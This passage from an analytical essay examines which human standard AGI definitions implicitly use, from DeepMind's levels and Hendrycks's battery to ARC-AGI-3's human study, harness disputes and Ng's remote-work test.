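Another commenter thought the average person was too low a standard for a different reason. Most people do not know the rules of chess, yet we would expect an AGI to play at a beginner's level. The commenter proposed that an AGI should do every computer task as well as the median human who has had a month of training in it. The essay's author broadly agreed, adding that a machine may need instruction too, since it could not already know an organisation's confidential procedures.

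Training makes the standard fairer, but the standard then describes many people again instead of one. A month on each of 1,000 tasks would take the clerk 83 years, so the trained median human has to be a different person for most tasks. Even if she had the time, as someone who is average overall she would be below the median on roughly half the tasks. She would fail a definition that its supporters meant to include people like her, unless they changed "every task" to "most tasks".

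### Half of all jobs

A post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, describes a conversation with a professor, Viliam Lisý, though its author admits to inventing most of the details. In the story, the professor proposes a test to settle whether a machine is an AGI: it should be able to replace more than half of all the jobs humans can do. He says an average human can do an average number of jobs after some training, so an AGI should too.

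The narrator replies that nobody has ever been able to do more than half of all jobs, let alone do them better than the average worker. The professor also makes a mistake, because the number of jobs an average person can do need not be close to half of all jobs. In the example with ten people, the average person can do two tasks out of ten.

One reader disagreed with the narrator. With about three weeks of training and a knowledge of every human language, this reader expected to manage more than half of human jobs, though not all at once, because many people work as cashiers, administrators or assembly-line workers, and those jobs are not very hard to learn. Another reader replied that the share depends on whether you count workers or occupations. In a group of 100 workers, 60 might share four common occupations while the other 40 each have an occupation of their own. Someone who learned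 the four common ones could then do the jobs of 60% of the workers but only 9% of the occupations.

The post then lists many definitions of AGI, including "Barnettian AGI", named after Matthew Barnett, who wrote it for the forecasting site Metaculus. Barnett commented that this definition was out of date and offered a stricter version of Turing's test. In this version, judges who are experts on AI question the machine and several human experts for at least two hours, and all the humans try to expose the machine. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

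An ordinary person would probably pass Barnett's test. It has five human participants, and half the judges must rate at least one of them less human than the test-taker. If the clerk took the machine's place and the judges could not tell the six people apart, each judge would have only a one-in-six chance of ranking her last. A laptop would not help her much, and it might hurt if it made her answers suspiciously fast and polished. Nearly every human should pass this test, although in the narrator's view no human passes the job test, which is also called a test of AGI.

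### The median skilled adult

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to specify more exactly which humans count. Their scale, which starts at "emerging", rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of non-physical tasks it covers. Above the emerging level, the ratings use percentiles. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th.

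The word "skilled" makes the competent level much harder to reach than it sounds, because the percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. If one adult in twenty can read a company's balance sheet, a system that matches the median of that group is better than 97.5% of all adults.

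The clerk may well be competent at paperwork, but she is worse than the median lawyer at law and the median programmer at programming. On a test with many specialist tasks she would rank as emerging, the level Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT in 2023. She would do far better on a test that covered only what most people can do, because nearly every adult would then count as skilled.

Morris and colleagues do not choose the tasks, and they hesitate to say how many a system must pass. (Google DeepMind's sampling proposal covers how to choose the people.) They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, partly because individual humans also have uneven abilities and "remain generally intelligent". This comes close to conceding that a real person would fail a test that required competence at everything.

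They also leave open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. Their example is a self-driving car. They would compare its safety with that of a driver who has modern safety aids, because real drivers have them. By the same reasoning, the clerk should have her spreadsheet in a test of office work. But then a system's rating depends on what software people use. If translators adopt a better program, the median translator improves, and a machine could drop from competent to emerging at translation without changing.

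The clerk and her laptop seem to count as general in this scheme, but at level 0, "No AI", because the scheme ranks AI systems and most of the intelligence here is human. The general example at level 0 is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service through which people do small online tasks for pay. The narrow examples include calculator software.

### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues use the same standard, a well-educated adult, for every task. To turn this standard into a test, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning and memory, each made up of narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory from decades of people's test results, and most major IQ tests now follow it.

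Each of the battery's ten abilities is worth 10% of the total, because their relative importance in an AI is unknown. In people, for example, reasoning about unfamiliar problems predicts performance on other cognitive tests, but this may not hold for AIs.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the causes of the Thirty Years' War | 8% | 9% |
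| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Multiply 2,405 by 61 | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a limerick from two days ago | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4% | 4% |
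| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a noisy recording | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Close browser tabs quickly with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, which is why people cite both figures. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-6 Astra had no official score.

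Hendrycks and colleagues rule out external tools in their tests of arithmetic, short lists and stored memories, though they allow a search engine for questions about current affairs. They restrict tools because they think a system can look more general than it is when it uses a strength in one area to make up for a serious weakness in another, which they call "capability contortion". For example, a model that cannot store new memories may keep everything in a very long prompt, and one that misremembers facts may search the web.

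Under the same rules, the clerk would lose most of the help her laptop gives her. Copying down the digits is a contortion in this sense, and so is Otto's use of his notebook. Clark and Chalmers would say that Otto knows the museum's address, but he would get no credit for it on the storage test.

Could a well-educated adult get 100% without the tools? Hendrycks and colleagues say that a perfect score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the battery, rather than someone with a college degree. Several items show how few people that is:

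- Full marks on the pattern puzzles require a result at or above the 90th percentile of a human population, so about nine people in ten lose points there.
- The speed section has ten tests, and each requires at least the average performance of a well-educated adult. If half of such adults passed each test and the results were unrelated, one in 1,024 would pass all ten. People who are quick at one thing tend to be quick at others, so the true share is higher, but it is surely well below half.
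- One memory task is to recall a set of 10 to 20 words after two days, with at least 90% of them right and few wrong additions.
- Visual processing includes making a short video, for instance of a grizzly bear catching a fish.

No unaided person, however well educated, could make the video, so none could score 100% on the battery. The paper acknowledges that people often need tools to express a complicated image, but it includes the image tasks anyway because turning ideas into pictures seems a critical part of general intelligence "in the modern era". The battery therefore forbids the clerk a notebook in one section but requires video production tools in another. An unaided person might score well above GPT-5's 57%, but the paper reports no human scores for the whole battery.

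### Objections to the battery

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the ten scores, because a brilliant result in mathematics can then hide a complete lack of memory. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. If the ability scores are s₁ to sₙ, then

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. For a system that scores 100 on one ability and 25 on another, the result is 62.5 at p = 1, 50 at p = 0 (where the formula becomes the geometric mean) and 40 at p = −1. Fourati takes the mean of all the results between p = −1 and p = 1. On his measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%.

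He points out that GPT-5, run at two settings, scored about 10% and 18% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, much closer to 24% than to 58%. But percentages from different tests can be close by coincidence, and one model's scores are weak evidence.

The measure looks worse when applied to people. Imagine someone with full marks in nine abilities and none in auditory processing, which is roughly the profile a deaf person could have. Her ordinary average is 90%, but she gets about 38% on Fourati's measure. Her score also depends on the tiny positive number he substitutes for each zero to keep the formula from breaking down. At p = 0, she scores 25% if that number is a millionth of full marks and 50% if it is a thousandth. Nobody would say that a deaf person is only 38% generally intelligent, so this result counts against the test.

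Fourati's underlying worry is still reasonable, and Hendrycks and colleagues share it. They say that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

A LessWrong post called *a bad definition of agi* instead questions the rule about tools, asking why web search is a contortion when "chain of thought", in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, is not. A model that reasons in writing also uses its strength in language to make up for a weakness in logic, and GPT-5 was allowed to do this in the test. The same question applies to the clerk, who may talk herself through a sum under her breath but may not write it down. It is not obvious that only writing it down would hide a missing ability.

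The post also argues that the battery assumes an AGI will be a single mind in one place. Its example is the Tines in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, wolf-like animals that think as one person in packs of four or five, though each member alone is no cleverer than a wolf. An examiner who switched off the links between a pack's members would conclude that no intelligent being was present. An examiner could make the same mistake with an AI made of several parts by counting some of them as external tools.

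According to the post, the paper's claim could be either that some AGIs will score 100% or that all of them will. If the clerk is generally intelligent and scores below 100%, then general intelligence does not guarantee a perfect score, and a machine that falls short might be generally intelligent too. A perfect score could still be good evidence of AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, is more favourable. It rates the battery highly for its long tradition of human testing and for naming a precise reference group, but says the choices about adapting and weighting the tests should be disclosed. The praise for precision seems too generous, because the thresholds behind "a well-educated adult" describe several different people. The battery requires the 90th percentile in pattern puzzles and the average in speed, and some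 of the mathematics comes from school competitions.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy's commentary on GPT-6 Astra, complains that Gary Marcus, one of the paper's co-authors, helped write this definition and then moved on to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. Forrester says AGI is here, based on criteria it wrote in August 2025. It didn't base that verdict on the battery, so the verdict doesn't show that Astra matches a well-educated adult. But the complaint shows that an argument about whether AGI has arrived can be an argument about which human a machine has to match.

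### A standard that no human meets

Yampolskiy's definition of generality does not mention humans, so he does not have to choose among them. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Humans are therefore not general if some agent can learn even one task that no human can.

Yampolskiy opens by imagining a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people would fail too, so the machine is human-level as promised. Yampolskiy argues that we expect more from an AGI than from a person, and he thinks "AGI" and "human-level AI" should not be synonyms.

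For his proof he needs tasks that people cannot learn at all, rather than ones they find hard. His examples are things that specialised AI systems could already do in 2020:

- estimate what someone's face looks like from a recording of their voice
- extract a password from the sound of typing
- predict a person's age, sex and smoking habits from a photograph of the retina

He says that "computer-unaided humans" have no ability of this kind and are unlikely to acquire it. "Unlikely" is not strong enough for a proof, so he suggests estimating how fast a person learns and showing that 120 years, a generous human lifetime, would not be enough to learn a task that a computer learns in seconds.

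Some of his evidence is less convincing. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who notes that people are good at finding short routes through a set of points but bad at finding the longest. They do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest point it has not visited. But anyone can learn that rule in a minute and follow it with a ruler, so the example shows only that people's untrained intuitions about long routes are poor.

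The retina is a better example. By Turing's argument, the clerk could in principle do a neural network's calculations on paper. Suppose the network needs four billion multiplications for each photograph, a normal number for image recognition. At three seconds per multiplication, without sleep, she would need about 380 years for one photograph. A laptop could do it in a few seconds or less. By the 120-year standard, the task is impossible for the unaided person but easy with a computer.

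Yampolskiy says only that people "armed with simple calculators" are no match for such problems, which leaves open whether a more powerful computer would make the clerk general on his terms. If the agent is the clerk alone, a laptop doesn't make her general, because she still can't tell from a retina whether someone smokes. If the agent is the clerk and her laptop together, it can learn whatever she or her software can learn. That is much more than she can learn alone, but it isn't everything, since another agent with a larger computer or a better learning method could learn something this pair can't.

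The same objection applies to machines. Any real system has limited memory and time, so GPT-6 Astra would probably fail Yampolskiy's definition too. He accepts that the standard is extreme and concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. A person's failure to meet the definition therefore doesn't show that it is flawed, but the definition is of little use for testing whether a machine has reached the human level.

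A human with a laptop would be fully general only if the laptop ran a system that was already general by itself. In that case, Yampolskiy says, the human adds nothing and becomes a bottleneck.

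## What did ARC-AGI-3 find when people and models took the same test?

ARC Prize paid hundreds of members of the public to play the games in ARC-AGI-3, and it believes this is the largest human study behind any AI benchmark. The players had no laptop, scratch pad or AI model, so their results give some idea of how the clerk would do unaided.

### From coloured grids to games

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change. The test-taker has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. This first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the 2025 competition.

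ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take more steps. People need about 300 seconds for each one, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. More than 400 people without special training took part, and ARC Prize kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it. Because of this rule, ARC Prize could already say that humans solve 100% of the test, even though the average participant solved about 60% of the puzzles they tried.

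In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small games, which the ARC Prize Foundation calls environments and describes in a technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, she presses one of at most five keys, undoes her last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing moves until she acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells her the rules or the goal.

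Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and the later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas about the world, such as that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals. The designers also ran programs that pressed keys at random, to make sure that no one could pass the later levels by luck alone.

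ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models through their makers' servers, and keeps the last 55 for its competition.

### All of the games, but 42% of the attempts

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 participants who came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They each received about $130, plus $5 per game solved. They had one attempt at each game but could restart the current level. Staff asked players to finish up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. The technical paper gives slightly different totals, with 486 people making 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

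Participants came from a wide range of jobs, and ARC Prize did not select them for any particular skill. It excluded the sessions of a few participants who rushed from game to game with little effort, so the results describe people who were trying, with an incentive of $5 a game.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a few rows in the table it published of attempts and solutions for the 25 public games give a rather different impression.

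| Game | Attempts | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

More than half of the attempts ended without a solution. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the attempts, but excluding it raises the share solved only slightly, to 45%.

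Both figures are correct because they count different things. The 100% is a panel score and counts games that at least two people solved, while the 42% counts attempts. The selection rules guaranteed the 100%. If fewer than two people solved a candidate game, its developer had to revise it, or ARC Prize left it out.

Two solvers out of ten is a low bar for a game that is supposed to be easy for humans. Suppose only one person in ten can solve a particular game. The chance that at least two of ten random testers solve it is

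1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 26%

So about a quarter of such games would be accepted. Most of the real games did better than this. In the published table, 16 of the 25 had five or more solvers.

No participant tried all 135 games, which would have taken 15 sessions at about nine games each, so we don't know whether any one person could solve them all. The table allows a rough estimate for the 25 public games. Only two of 14 people solved bp35, so if those 14 were typical, at most about 14% of people could solve all 25, and the share would be that high only if everyone who can solve bp35 can also solve the rest. If success at one game were unrelated to success at another, the chance of solving all 25 would be about one in five billion. The true figure must be well above that because people who are good at one puzzle game are usually good at others, but an average clerk would almost certainly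 leave some games unfinished.

The 100% figure is not a typical person's score. OpenAI estimated from the official logs of the public games that the average human tester scored 48%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a post in his newsletter about AI, writes that humans reliably score above 90%. OpenAI had a reason to welcome a low number, because it was defending a model that had just scored 38.3%, but 48% fits the table much better than 90% does.

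### Counting the moves

The 48% is not a share of games solved, since ARC-AGI-3 gives credit for individual levels and for using few moves. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the player uses *a* actions, her score for the level is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

With a baseline of 10 actions, a player who uses 10 scores 100%, one who uses 20 scores 25%, and one who uses 100 scores 1%. Without squaring, the second player would score 50%, which ARC Prize thinks is too generous for someone who needed twice as many actions. Squaring also means that players get almost no credit for trying everything until something works.

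Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. The score for a game is the weighted average of its level scores, with zero for any level the player did not complete. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the player completed, so fast play on the early levels can't make up for missing the last one. The final result is the average over all games.

The game bp35 has nine levels, whose weights add up to 45. Someone who completes eight and then gets stuck can still score up to 36/45, or 80%. Only two of the 14 people finished bp35, but at least ten completed six or more levels. Partial credit like this is how the average score can be 48% when the solution rate is 42%.

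These figures cover only the public games, and it is less clear how people would do on the others. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder for both people and AI, but ARC Prize says in its current testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the official harness, which fits the paper's account better than the policy's. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the public set, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes.

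### The changes of April 2026

When the test came out, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result, and the maximum score on a level was 100%. Players then submitted nearly a million results on the public games, and ARC Prize found two problems.

One was luck, because in at least one level an early choice that the player couldn't judge could rule out the lowest possible number of actions. If a tester guessed right and set a tight baseline, everyone who guessed wrong lost points however well they played afterwards. ARC Prize therefore moved the baseline to the median player. If six of ten testers complete a level, in 18, 20, 25, 30, 32 and 45 actions, the old baseline is 20 and the new one is 30, because ARC Prize takes the higher of the two middle values when the number of players is even. The change raises the score for using 30 actions from 44% to 100%.

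The other problem was that a player could beat the baseline easily on most levels, do slightly worse on one, and end up below 100%. ARC Prize raised the maximum for a level to 115% so that good levels can make up for a weak one. In a game with five levels, a player who scores 115% on the first four and 70% on the last now gets 100%. Under the old cap she would have got 90%. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap along with the ratio, which would allow 132%, but the text of the paper and the announcement both give 115%.)

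ARC Prize says the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and models. This is plausible for the models of the time, which scored under 1%, but less plausible for people, because a typical finisher's score could more than double on a level like the one above and the announcement doesn't show the calculation.

Even after the change, typical play would not be enough for the clerk to score 100%, because the median covers only the players who completed the level, and many did not. Uneven play also lowers her score. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on each of two equally weighted levels, and she takes 15 on one and 30 on the other. She scores 115% and 44%, an average of 80%. *ARC-AGI-3* counts the test as beaten when a system matches human efficiency on average across all the private games. Most of the humans in the study would probably fall short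 of that standard.

Models face a limit that the human players did not. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because long runs are expensive. According to the paper, this hardly affects the score, since a level that takes five times as many actions is worth only 4%. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a model stopped on level 2 never reaches level 3. In a six-level game, a model that matches the baseline on every level except level 2, where it needs six times as many actions, would score about 91% without the limit and about 5% with it. Models may rarely recover after such a slow level, but people who were slow to catch on could keep playing as long as they had time left.

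### GPT-4o and 8,000 guesses

Arguments about what equipment a model may use began well before ARC-AGI-3. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1. The model did badly when it had to produce the answer grid directly, so Greenblatt had it write about 8,000 short Python programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the hidden rule. His software ran every program on the puzzle's worked examples, threw out the ones that gave wrong grids, and used the rest to choose an answer.

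He got about 50% on a public set of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the record on the secret set rose from 33% to 55.5% over that year, though scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

GPT-4o supplied the guesses, the Python interpreter checked them, and Greenblatt designed the procedure and wrote careful instructions for the model. A defender of the result could argue that people also guess and check, and that GPT-4o must have had some grasp of the puzzles, because random programs would almost never work. But people spend about 30 seconds on each puzzle, which leaves no time for thousands of guesses. Reading one program a minute, the clerk would need 133 hours just to read the programs for one puzzle.

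In ARC-AGI-3, this method uses up actions because each guess has to be tried out in the game. Thinking uses none, so a model can save actions by reasoning about the game before it moves. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned the mechanics of unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of a game and plan moves.

### Why ARC Prize kept harnesses out

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize gave every model on its official leaderboard the same short prompt and no tools. It wanted to measure the models without counting the intelligence of the engineers who had prepared them for the games. It also released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made, to show how little a score on those games can mean.

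*ARC-AGI-3* also describes an experiment in which researchers were hired to build harnesses for three of the public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), and the harnesses were then tested on the whole public set. One, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search the record of its own moves. With this harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87, but on bp35 it scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that engineered harnesses work on games their designers have seen but do not carry over to new ones.

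The example supports that conclusion less well than it seems. The paper doesn't list tr87 among the three games the researchers worked on, so the harness apparently carried over to one new game and failed on another, bp35. A smaller share of people finished bp35 than any other public game. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because most people who tried bp35 completed several levels, while Opus 4.6 made no progress.

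Some later evidence supports ARC Prize's position. According to ARC Prize, The Duck, a winning entry in the first round of its 2026 competition, uses a fairly small open model that writes and runs its own code. Tufa Labs, which built The Duck, found that hand-made tools hurt performance. It credits the gains to better models and to models that can process images.

### Two settings, two scores

By July 2026 the argument had moved from special tools to the more basic question of whether a model keeps its reasoning between moves. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly in the official harness. The model reasons privately before each move, and the harness discarded this reasoning after the move. On the next turn the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but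 not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every time.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the record holds about 43 pictures. After 50 moves, the harness had probably dropped the start of the game.

OpenAI changed both things by keeping the private reasoning and replacing the cut-off with "compaction", which summarizes the model's older history. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games and produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT already works this way.

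Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He thought comparisons might be uneven when companies use different settings, but found this acceptable as long as they report the settings and costs clearly.

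ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes, and 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, which makes both of OpenAI's changes. The adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. ARC Prize adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This presumably refers to the adapter run, since a model that efficient would be very unlikely to score as low as 62.7%.

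Those costs come to about $342 and $475 per game. A human tester cost about $14 per game in basic pay, plus $5 if the tester solved it, excluding the cost of staff and the room. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it is based only on the number of moves.

Much of the news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch story did too. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still eight times as high.

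Other models also gain from harnesses. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% officially, but TNW reports that it completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. The vendor of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for the same model using its software. That result is the vendor's own, and for the reasons ARC Prize gives, it would be weak evidence if it came from the public games.

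Since September, ARC Prize has reported the two conditions separately. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize keeps code execution and other tools off unless it says otherwise. It does not turn on web search, which could leak the semi-private games. In late October 2026, the news site EconoTimes was still reporting the same two scores for Astra.

### Memory, notepad or outside help?

One view is that people's scores should be compared with Astra's score with the adapter, because the adapter only gives Astra what the human players already had, a memory of what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Nobody tested people under anything like the standard harness. To do that to the clerk, the examiner would have to replace her after every move with an identical colleague, who could read her notes but could not ask her what she had been planning.

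The opposing view is that the adapter gives Astra more than a memory. A computer can store text exactly, while a person forgets most of what she thought 200 moves ago. Compaction resembles a page of good notes, and the human players had no paper. When ARC Prize previewed the games in 2025, it listed memory among the abilities they were meant to test and described it as how a test-taker chooses to store information for later. If the provider's software does the storing, the model makes fewer of those choices.

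OpenAI's engineers designed the adapter, but that is a weak reason to call it outside help. They also designed Astra, and the clerk did not design her own memory either. The Duke harness was suspect because people had built it with particular games in mind. Compaction contains nothing about coloured grids and would be just as useful for hours of paperwork.

TNW points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to none, which complicates the case for calling the adapter a memory of past reasoning. Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so some other part of the set-up, perhaps the fuller record of the game, must account for much of the result.

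On balance, the adapter score seems better for comparing models with people, and the standard score for comparing models that ran in the same harness. ARC Prize could test how much the lack of paper matters by giving some human players a notepad. The objection about notes would lose most of its force if those players did no better. If they did much better, the present baseline would be too low for a model with a written record or a clerk with a laptop.

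### Did everyone get the same instructions?

ARC Prize says that people and models received the same prompt and the same list of available actions, in answer to the complaint that the people knew more about the controls. It also says that neither learned the test came from ARC Prize. People press buttons or keys to take the same actions that a model names in its reply.

The prompt for models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It then explains how to format a reply and what carries over to the next turn, which a person would not need. So the claim probably means that neither people nor models got any hints about the games.

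However, the people looked at a coloured picture, while OpenAI says its model received each picture as text. Most people can see at a glance that a group of red cells forms a square, but a model that reads the grid row by row has to work this out. *ARC-AGI-3* answers the objection that this puts models at a disadvantage by citing the 97.1% on tr87, which shows that a model can play well from text. One game could not show that the format made no difference, but Astra's 99.9% makes it hard to argue that the format was a serious obstacle by September.

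### Practice

The players in San Francisco had never seen the games, and ARC Prize wants the same to be true of the models. For the semi-private games, this seems to be largely true, because ARC Prize requires companies not to keep the data. But a company can still train its model on thousands of similar games.

Something like this may have happened with the older puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the correct colours, but the prompt mentioned neither colours nor the name of the test. The model's training data evidently included ARC puzzles, though this does not show that it included the answers.

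Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose fast enough to raise the same suspicion. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 in the spring of 2026. By late July, Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning and noted that Opus 5 had turned some of the games into algebra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles.

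The article cites Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning runs. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On a game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but on one that combined rules in a less common way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of the same type, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

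People can practise too. If the clerk spent a month on the 25 public games and others like them, she would probably do much better on the private ones than someone who hadn't practised. ARC Prize has no baseline for practised players because it designed the study to measure first encounters.

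## What would a test of remote work at a computer measure?

The people who played ARC-AGI-3 had no laptop, and staff stopped them after half an hour on any one game. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes something much closer to the clerk's ordinary working week. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online education company Coursera, calls his proposal the Turing-AGI Test. It gives the person and the machine the same computer, and it would run roughly like this:

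1. The test-taker is either an AI system or a skilled professional. Each gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and the video-calling program Zoom, but no webcam.
2. A judge designs several days of work, all of it done through the computer, and tells neither test-taker in advance what it will be.
3. The test-taker gets some training, for example as a call-centre operator.
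4. The test-taker then does the job, in this case taking calls, with feedback along the way.
5. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Training followed by work is Ng's example, and a judge could design something else.

Ng wants the test to measure useful work, without requiring the machine to pretend to be a person. He says that in the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's test, programs needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, perhaps more than they needed intelligence. He also distrusts benchmarks with fixed questions, because developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly, and because any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. A judge who can invent any task can check how broad a system's abilities are.

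This freedom makes results harder to compare. If two companies' systems get different jobs, it is hard to tell which system did better. If they get the same job a month apart, the second company may know the job in advance.

Ng also wants to counter exaggerated claims about AGI, which he says discourage school students from studying certain subjects and mislead chief executives about what to invest in. He would welcome either a winner or a competition that every system failed, since universal failure might prevent an investment bubble.

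His letter leaves unclear what the skilled human is skilled at. The judge keeps the job secret from her too, so she could be an engineer who has to learn call-centre work in the same few days as the machine. But "as well as a skilled human" could also mean as well as an experienced operator. The clerk has a fair chance of matching the engineer, but would probably lose to an operator with ten years' experience.

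### Nilsson's jobs and OpenAI's charter

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested replacing Turing's test with an "employment test", in a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. To pass it, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Researchers could track progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines".

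Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs according to his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. His examples include programmer, paralegal and proofreader, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. The clerk's laptop would be little help with roofing. If she could do 30 of the 1,500 jobs acceptably, she would score 2%.

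Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and answered, "After all, humans do all of those things." That is a panel score, because it counts what humans can do as a group. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) leaned towards Nilsson's test as a working definition of AGI but admitted that it was a bit unfair. It doubted that any single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs. It thought that many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they could spend a whole lifetime on each skill, and that an AGI would learn much faster. MIRI therefore defended the test by appealing to what people could learn in many lifetimes, which is far more than any worker can do.

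Nilsson did not say what fraction of jobs a machine must be able to do to count as human-level, or whose work sets the standard for "acceptably". He required only that the machine be capable of doing the jobs, whether or not employers use it, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did.

Later summaries sometimes narrow the test. In a 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, the machine has to do one economically important job at least as well as humans do. Any competent bookkeeper would pass that version, and so might a machine that can only keep books.

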